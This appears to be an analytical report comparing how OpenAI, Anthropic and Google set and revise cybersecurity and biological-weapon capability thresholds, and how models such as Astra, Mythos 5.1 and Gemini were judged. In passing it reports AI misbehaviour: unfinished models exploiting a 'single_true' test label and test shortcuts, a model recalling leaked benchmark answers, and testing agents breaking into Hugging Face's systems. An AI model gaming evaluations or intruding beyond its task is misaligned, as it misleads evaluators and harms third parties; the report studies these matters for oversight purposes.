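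The May wording is easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace the specialist in a project to make a weapon as damaging as COVID-19, which would not have been enough under the old wording. A model that greatly speeds up work on a far worse weapon but cannot replace the specialist does not cross the new threshold, though it might have crossed the old one. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision better reflects the threat it has in mind, and does not report whether the verdict on any model would change.

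### OpenAI between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) kept only the top two levels and reworded both. Some of the changes made the levels harder to reach, and others made them easier to reach.

| What the model can do | 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
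|---|---|---|
| Help an expert create a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
| Help anyone, even without training, create a known biological threat | Critical | High |
| Exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Persuade as effectively as someone who can change a whole country's opinion | High | Not covered |

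The change in the third row later affected a verdict. The beta's first test for Critical in cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which probably no evidence could have established. OpenAI reduced this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra was Critical, it described an ability that fits the newer wording. Under the beta, the same evidence would have been enough only if it met the second test, which covers new kinds of attack that a model plans and carries out by itself. OpenAI left that test unchanged in 2025.

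OpenAI said it removed "low" and "medium" because they played no operational part in its work. But under the beta, the company would run the same tests without safeguards and then with them, and could release a model only if the second result was "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) overstated the change by reporting it as the end of a promise not to release anything above medium risk. The beta already allowed the release of a model with high underlying ability if its safeguards brought the second score down. In version 2, OpenAI drops the second run, which it calls a "flawed approach", and assesses each safeguard separately.

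OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because, in its view, persuasion did not meet the new definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. OpenAI had rated earlier models such as o1 "medium" for persuasion, which did not prevent their release, so the change lifted no restriction on any known model. However, OpenAI would no longer rate later models for persuasion under this framework. Five months after the removal, Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, and in May 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

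Under the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if the company forecast that a model would reach High, it had to have stronger security in place by the time the model got there. Its preparedness team had to forecast changes in risk and report every month to the company's leaders and board. The framework also called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In one of its examples, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and project that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training because of that projection alone, until it has adequate safeguards.

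In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described forecasting as part of the preparedness team's job. Version 2, published two months later, contains neither the monthly report nor the rule about doubled compute. A forecast of Critical still triggers extra safeguards, but a forecast of High now only prompts the company to start work on them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the change in tests to better reasoning methods, which let the company improve models more often and sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on training computation could miss such improvements. That reason does not explain why OpenAI dropped the monthly forecasts, since faster progress makes them more useful. For Astra, OpenAI's first public warning came 25 days before its verdict, compared with six months in the beta's example, although the company may have known earlier.

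Version 2 also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI was still revising the framework when it paused some training in August 2026. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the verdict on Astra. The old wording of the threshold was therefore still in force when a model reached it, but OpenAI had to work out the required safeguards when it already had that model.

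### Google narrows its levels and adds a lower tier

Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the third version, published in September 2025, narrowed the definitions of Google's critical capability levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment. They do not compare the old and new definitions or name a model whose status changed. A narrower definition normally means that a model must be more dangerous to cross the threshold, though Google says it still applies some safeguards before that point.

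Other parts of the update widened the policy. The new level for harmful manipulation covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google also extended its safety reviews, which had covered only outside releases, to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities. In April 2026, it added the tracked capability levels, a lower tier at which a model just outside the narrowed definition for weapons could still receive a formal verdict. During the seven months before that change, such a model might have received no formal verdict.

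### Whether developers should fix their tests in advance

The companies have good evidence that tests become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. If OpenAI had promised in 2025 to judge Astra by the original benchmark alone, the perfect score would have shown little about how the model handles unfamiliar flaws. A fixed test can also signal danger too early, as Anthropic concluded about autonomous replication, or miss a danger that its writers hadn't thought of.

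Critics reply that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it whenever a model approaches the threshold. The company has the most to gain from a change then, and it knows more about the model than anyone outside. Even an honest company will find faults in a strict threshold faster than in a lenient one, because only the strict one constrains it. Frequent changes also leave forecasters without a fixed threshold to predict.

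Most of the October 2024 amendments fit the companies' account. Anthropic gave specific reasons, no model is known to have been near the threshold, and ambiguous results now counted against a model. The removal of the buffer is harder to defend, because nothing as easy to check replaced it. The critics' account better fits March 2025, when Anthropic dropped a promise shortly before it was due, and it best fits the removal of the lower automated-research threshold in February 2026. That threshold was hard to judge, but Anthropic could have clarified it or kept it as a warning. OpenAI's change to the Critical cybersecurity threshold counts against the critics' account, because it made a verdict that would burden the company more likely. The rewording of Anthropic's weapons threshold and Google's narrower definitions fit either account, because neither company has published how the same model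 would be judged under the old and new wordings.

Much of the dispute comes from treating thresholds and tests alike. Developers need to replace tests often, but they could keep a threshold's wording fixed for any model already in training and apply changes only to later models. When they replace a test, they could run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results, as statistical agencies do when they change how they measure inflation. This would take little extra work for automated tests. Anthropic could have dropped the safeguards attached to its entry-level researcher threshold and still reported whether each new model had crossed it.

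## Cybersecurity verdicts on released models

OpenAI changed its standard of evidence for the Critical cybersecurity threshold while it assessed Astra in August and September 2026, but it did not change the threshold's wording. By comparison, Google DeepMind has reported several times that its Gemini models set off its cybersecurity alert but did not reach the critical capability level.

### From High to a possible Critical

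OpenAI's models first had to pass through the High level. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* reported that scores on the company's internal capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI warned that coming models might reach High, where they could write working exploits for unknown flaws or help with stealthy break-ins at companies. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.)

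In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, its usual phrase for precautionary treatment. By August it was saying that it had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, which reads more like a judgment that they had crossed the threshold. Precautionary safeguards against attackers also hinder defenders because, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* points out, the two groups often need the same knowledge.

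A model meets the 2025 definition of Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of "all severity levels" and write working exploits for them, and can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can mount a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws harder to exploit.

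On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It had a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts, but it published no scores. It also did not describe what result would have let it rule out Critical, so outsiders could not tell whether further testing could realistically have cleared the model.

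Because of this doubt, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

The slowdown was a response to a security incident as well as to the threshold. Shortly before, agents running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterward. Astra was not involved in the intrusion, which happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical.

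By 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, it was using a positive-evidence standard and citing attacks that Astra had completed. It released the model two days later with a system card, a long report on its tests and safeguards.

This change of standard made little difference to how OpenAI handled Astra, because most of the stricter controls were already in place and the later test results were clear enough to satisfy both standards. If those results had been inconclusive, as a future model's may be, OpenAI could have released Astra as a High model under the later standard but not under the earlier one.

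### The evidence for the Critical verdict

OpenAI first cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The test contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and a model earns credit for each step towards a working exploit. It has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any of them succeeds. Astra achieved a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting.

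OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of ExploitBench's answers in training, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. Even without contamination, ExploitBench would have been weak evidence about whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, because it covers known flaws in one component, outside a complete browser, while the threshold is about unknown flaws in many systems.

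On the fresher version that OpenAI built in response, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws along the way, so the test accidentally came closer to the threshold. Another new test, Sandbox Bench, measured this ability directly. Its 22 challenges are based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one involve unknown flaws. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. However, OpenAI does not rely on this software as its main defence, so these successes were not against a hardened system.

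OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess whether a model had reached High, its internal capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. It retired the capture-the-flag challenges about a year after a model scored 27% on them. One of the replacements, SRE-Bench, is unlikely to last that long. It tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of its challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Astra's predecessor.

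The system card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test but none for the cybersecurity benchmarks. Readers can see that Astra improved greatly over GPT-5.6 Sol, but not which score would have suggested Critical. A forecaster who had correctly predicted all of Astra's benchmark results would therefore still have had to guess the verdict.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, its central part, and asked it to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. Astra also had standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

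After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also got from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI left the weaker first build out of its 1 September announcement. It also wrote that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, while the system card describes an attack that Astra finished with one. Neither difference changes the outcome, because the attack on the official release worked. But readers of the announcement alone would think the browser trial went more smoothly than it did, and would not know that the experts had misjudged for more than a day how well protected their target was.

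### What counts as a hardened target

OpenAI also had Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, examine Astra before release. In Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, a model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Some of the challenges Astra solved involved previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

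This seems to contradict OpenAI's account of the browser and operating system. Comparing the published results with the first condition for Critical shows where the evidence is firm and where it is thin:

| Wording of the threshold | OpenAI's expert trials | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | Yes | Yes |
| "All severity levels" | No breakdown by severity | Some severe flaws; no full breakdown |
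| "Many" systems | One browser and one operating system described | 86 of 226 challenges solved |
| "Hardened" | Official browser release; hardened operating system | No success on fully hardened targets |
| "Critical" systems | Widely used products, not named | Included a widely used cloud database |
| "Without human intervention" | No expert ideas, but one request to switch to the official browser | No details of human involvement |

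The two testers may have meant the same thing by "hardened" but got different results because they tested differently. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of helpers and, for the browser, a total of 41 hours. Irregular tested without public internet access. If these differences explain the gap, OpenAI's result should count for more, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that it needed more time or better tools.

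OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI seems to have counted the official release of a major browser, with all the protections that ordinary users get, as hardened. Irregular reported successful attacks on browsers but none on "fully hardened" targets, so it had either tested browsers with weaker protections or used a stricter definition. The system card defines neither term. If Irregular's definition was stricter, both accounts can be true, and the Critical verdict depends on using OpenAI's less demanding one.

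That reading is reasonable, because an attacker who can break into a browser that millions of people use can cause severe harm without defeating a specially protected one. The word "many" is harder to justify. OpenAI's trials give two detailed examples, and the evidence for a wider range of targets comes mainly from Irregular's 86 successes, none of which were against fully hardened targets. The threshold requires many systems that are also hardened, but the evidence for "hardened" comes from OpenAI's trials and the evidence for "many" comes mainly from Irregular's.

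OpenAI's plain-language summary makes the gap less visible. It describes Astra as able to attack "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The formal wording is stricter, requiring "critical" systems and no human intervention. Irregular's other tests may be better evidence for the second condition, on carrying out whole attacks. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

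Irregular's seven failures are also a small sample. If results were independent, a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge of that difficulty would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Astra is therefore unlikely to defeat the best-protected targets regularly, but it may sometimes succeed. OpenAI was right to prefer the cautious verdict, although its published evidence that Astra has a dangerous new ability is stronger than its evidence that the model meets every part of the threshold.

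The meaning of "hardened" will also change over time. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives changing defences as a reason clear cybersecurity thresholds are difficult to set. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. Once they fix those flaws, the next model will face a better-protected browser, and a failure there would not mean that it is less capable than Astra.

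### Google's alerts without a crossing

A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cybersecurity if it gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To estimate that uplift, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack cost the attackers and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

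The company turned this analysis into a set of 50 challenges, each testing a single skill that attackers need. Twelve of them are hard enough for experienced professionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the eleven, but experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

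Only one hard challenge in the old set remained unsolved, so the set could no longer measure how far Gemini 3 Pro was from the critical level. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks with several consecutive stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

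Google DeepMind therefore used one measure to trigger the alert and a harder one to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is sensible because a warning should come early, but the harder test also measures something different from the threshold. In a hypothetical attack with five stages that cost $20,000 each, a model that does four of them almost for free, leaving a human to do the fifth, cuts the attacker's cost from $100,000 to about $20,000. The model still scores zero on the harder test if it cannot complete the attack alone.

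The company expects AI to make attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills, so a model could help attackers without completing attacks by itself. The company used its cost estimates to interpret the scores, but the report does not give a figure for how much Gemini 3 Pro would save an attacker. The score of zero out of 13 shows that the model could not reliably carry out complete attacks by itself. Whether it gave human attackers significant uplift depends on partial successes that the company did not publish.

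Thirteen failures are better evidence than Irregular's seven, especially since Google DeepMind allows between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. But a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Google DeepMind called these results "preliminary" but still regarded them as confirming that the model was below the critical level. OpenAI took the opposite position on Astra, also based on preliminary results, though its results were high scores rather than zeros.

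Google DeepMind's stated policy also used a rule-out standard. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, if the company cannot exclude a crossing, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards. The company could not rule out a crossing on weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but later concluded that the model was below the level. OpenAI's doubt about Astra ended in a Critical verdict, so an early "cannot rule out" can precede either decision.

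Later reports contain fewer details about cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but additional testing found that it remained below the critical level. The card gives no cybersecurity scores, not even an update on the 13 complete attacks. The company also tested Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing power on reasoning. Deep Think did considerably worse once the testers accounted for its cost, and extra computing power did not reveal greater ability.

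In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relied mostly on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the new model showed no material gain in dangerous abilities. Earlier models had set off the cybersecurity alert, so the company retested that area and found Gemini 3.5 Flash below the critical level, again without giving scores. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported in July that Gemini 3.6 Flash came with stronger safeguards against cyber misuse.

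The first alert prompted Google to look more closely, as intended, but outsiders have learned little from the alerts since then. The safety buffer gives no reassurance about a model already above the alert threshold. The reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro would look much the same whether the models were just over the alert threshold or just short of the critical level. Google's tracked capability levels do not cover cybersecurity.

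Google was more cautious about releasing Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was offering the model first to a selected group of cyber defenders. The model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published later that month, assesses the model against the cybersecurity critical level and separately describes elicitation and outside testing.

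Argon and Astra are close on ordinary cybersecurity benchmarks. In Google DeepMind's published comparison, Argon scored 42.0% on ExploitGym and Astra scored 42.4%. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws in browser components, Argon scored 83.4% and Astra 85.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, beat Astra on both, scoring 54.8% on ExploitGym and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. If OpenAI's Critical threshold were Astra's score on either test, Argon would fall just short and Carbon would exceed it.

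These scores do not oblige Google to reach the same verdict as OpenAI, because ExploitGym starts from known flaws, while OpenAI based its decision largely on Astra's attacks through unknown ones. Google's critical level also depends on expected harm to the world. Still, the scores give outsiders a reason to ask how Google's models would perform in the trials that led to OpenAI's verdict. Google could answer by testing its models on the same browser release and operating system, with the same tools, number of hours and ban on expert hints.

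## Biological risk: test scores and trials with people

OpenAI and Anthropic define their main biological thresholds by how much a model helps people, but they judge whether a model has crossed them mostly by how well it does on tests by itself and what a few experts think of it. Trials that compare people with and without a model match the thresholds' definitions much more closely, but they are slow, and their results so far only partly agree with the test scores.

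### Astra and the High threshold

In September 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI assumes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice and seldom write down. It therefore gave Astra four tests on spotting and fixing laboratory mistakes. For each test it reports a raw score, which gives no credit for refusals, and a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as a right answer.

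| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, on published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

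OpenAI's adjustment gives Astra credit for questions that it refused or answered only in part. With or without this adjustment, Astra passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench and failed ProtocolQA. On the tacit knowledge test, it passed only with the adjustment. It answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and needed 48 to pass, and the adjustment added 16, for a total of 54.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested Astra and used a third rule, which leaves refused questions out of the count. If none of the 16 refused questions earned credit in the raw score, Astra fully answered 44 questions and got 38 right, or 86%, which would also pass. But Astra may have refused the questions closest to weapons work, and nobody knows whether it would have done as well on those.

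Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound, which makes sense in a safety test, but it also raises the score whenever training makes a model more reluctant to answer. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. Forecasting the adjusted score would therefore have required forecasting Astra's refusals as well as its knowledge. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, one trained not to refuse, as intended under its framework and as it did for the Critical tests.

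OpenAI based its thresholds on the scores of small groups of experts. For three of the tests, it set the threshold at roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of their peers. It estimated that score from 36 virologists for the virology test, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With only 12 people, the threshold depends on the scores of two or three of them. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI instead took the experts' most common answer to each question and used the combined score of those answers. That threshold is probably harder to pass, since a group's most common answer tends to be more accurate than a typical member's.

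ProtocolQA uses well-known procedures with glaring errors, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures with subtler errors. As one would expect, the experts found TroubleshootingBench harder, but Astra scored higher on it than on ProtocolQA. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that both tests measure the same skill, and OpenAI doesn't explain it.

Three of Astra's four adjusted scores were above their cutoffs, so OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, are at or near saturation, and it may retire them. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed.

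OpenAI adds that further "wet-lab" studies, in which people do real laboratory work, might change its conclusion. Yet it writes in the summary of the same assessment that it "determined" that Astra reaches High. The safeguards are the same whether the rating is a determination or a precaution, but someone checking a forecast could conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold only if it is a determination.

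### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI considers a model Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens among the obstacles. Its four current tests all concern biological design, and in each one the model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments on harmless or low-risk material.

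| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

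Astra passed none of them. It came closest on the virus shells, where a simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra's score was about three quarters of the way from there to the threshold, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done just as well.

OpenAI calls all four lines preliminary. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and said each of those three was difficult to set. The verdict therefore depends on choices the company expects to revise. If its advisers had recommended 0.50 for the virus shells, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed that test.

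OpenAI also reported two older tests for the last time. In one, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some unfinished versions of the model worked it out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". The label did not reveal which protein was right, but knowing that there was only one raises the success rate of a random guess from about 3% (one of 31 possible non-empty sets) to 20%. OpenAI's threshold was 30%.

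The other retired test asked the model to design stretches of DNA and compared its designs with those of a free program. Other AI models judged the results, and nobody checked them in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that a strong model might come to imitate the judges' mistakes. Astra failed both retired tests and did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on each, so retiring them didn't hide a worryingly high score.

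OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two levels. For High, it took precautions because of high test scores, without evidence that Astra had helped novices get further, and left it to later studies to show that the precautions were unnecessary. This is in effect a rule-out standard. For Critical, OpenAI used something much closer to a positive-evidence standard, taking the absence of any passing score as enough to conclude that the model did not need Critical treatment. It did not claim to have ruled out the threshold, which it had tried and failed to do for cybersecurity in August.

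OpenAI justifies the difference by arguing that predicting the effect of a small change to a familiar protein is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly at the first is unlikely to manage the second. This is reasonable, but the tests cover only one of the obstacles OpenAI names. SecureBio also found progress that the four scores hardly reflect. When it asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

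### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic also has two levels, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. CB-2 is the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May, and a model now reaches it if it can replace a leading specialist.

Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model qualifies for CB-1. It treats its strong models as if they do, including Claude Mythos 5.1, which it assessed on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, for general release. Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic has little reason to settle the question, and it says it may spend less time on it.

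Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It also scored 58% on a set of virology questions that appears to be the one OpenAI uses, since both companies report the same expert average of 22.1%. Anthropic considers a model notable once it matches that average, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%. A model that scored 25% would therefore cross only Anthropic's threshold, but the difference doesn't matter for models that score as high as Mythos 5.1.

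In every assessment since June, Anthropic has concluded, with some hesitation, that its models do not reach CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The old wording of the threshold required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic did not specify how destructive the attackers' weapons would be, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed the threshold under that wording either. But the case was close, and the result may have depended on the new wording, which requires a model to replace a team's specialist rather than help the team.

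In July Anthropic faced the opposite problem when Claude Opus 5 matched or slightly outscored Mythos 5 on automated tests, but the company judged it less capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports only automated tests, with no expert sessions or trials with people. Anthropic based its judgment partly on a small experiment in which the models had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

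Long projects probably reveal weaknesses that short tests miss. But Anthropic ran the experiment only three times, with an early version of Opus 5 and at two settings, so chance may explain much of the gap. Based on this judgement, Anthropic released Opus 5 without the extra restrictions on biology research, beyond those for CB-1, that it had given Mythos 5.

Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 on the virology questions by 59% to 56%, but after Anthropic updated the test software, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic reasonably does not consider differences of this size meaningful, so the test can no longer rank its best models.

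Anthropic has also changed what counts as "high concern" on one of its tests, which measures whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that manufacturers use. In July, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens with every method. Anthropic did not explain the change. It doubts that the test predicts real success and plans to drop it, and neither verdict seems to have depended on it. But a forecast about "high concern" made in July would have referred to a different standard by September.

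### Why Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2

Mythos 5.1 scored highly on both automated CB-2 tests. One test involves analysing and designing RNA sequences, and 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken it. Anthropic set two marks for the model's average score, one high enough to beat three quarters of these people and one equal to the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed only the lower mark. On the prediction part, however, its average beat 90% of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat them all.

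The other test, like OpenAI's, concerns virus shells used in gene therapy. Anthropic considers a model notable if its own reasoning beats a simple use of the same protein model that OpenAI takes as its baseline. OpenAI sets its threshold at more than twice its baseline score. The two tests use different data and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical because its scores were too low. Mythos 5.1 scored high, but Anthropic still concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic regards good scores on these tests as necessary for the dangerous ability but not sufficient.

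Its denial therefore rests on trials with people, chiefly "red teaming", in which experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The experts found that the model seldom produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged it, and sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers.

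These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist. But the three chemists disagreed so much that the result depends heavily on whom the company invites. Most of the testers also used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in that version than in the released model, and says this "modestly" reduces its confidence. If so, the tests were biased towards finding the model safe.

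A separate exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise.

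This is evidence that a model can substitute for some specialist knowledge. It does not establish that Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, because the plant specialists were not necessarily world leaders and the teams only had to produce a plan. Every team also had the model, so the trial did not test whether the task was impossible without it, as seven of nine participants thought.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, mainly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. This time Anthropic applied the extra biology restrictions. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. He wrote that graders estimated people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus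 5.5. If the 16-hour exercise counts as two working days, the estimated speed-up grew from about fourfold to more than sevenfold in seven weeks. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know how high the numbers would have to be to change it. Anthropic has no fixed answer, because its policy names no deciding test. It compares each model with the one before, so small gains can add up unnoticed, as they can in Meta's uplift studies. Mythos 5 was already a close call, and Anthropic described the gains of Mythos 5.1 over it as modest. Comparing every later model with Mythos 5 as well would guard against missing such a buildup.

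### What happens when novices use the models

Controlled trials measure uplift directly, and uplift can be large for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

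Four of the task sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models outscored those experts on three. This agrees well with the companies' test scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's score tends to overstate how well a beginner will do with its help, even on written tasks.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. Participants did laboratory tasks that together stand in for a demanding virology procedure. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had used a model. Access to models did not substantially increase the number of people who completed the complex procedures, but it was associated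 with a modest improvement in performance.

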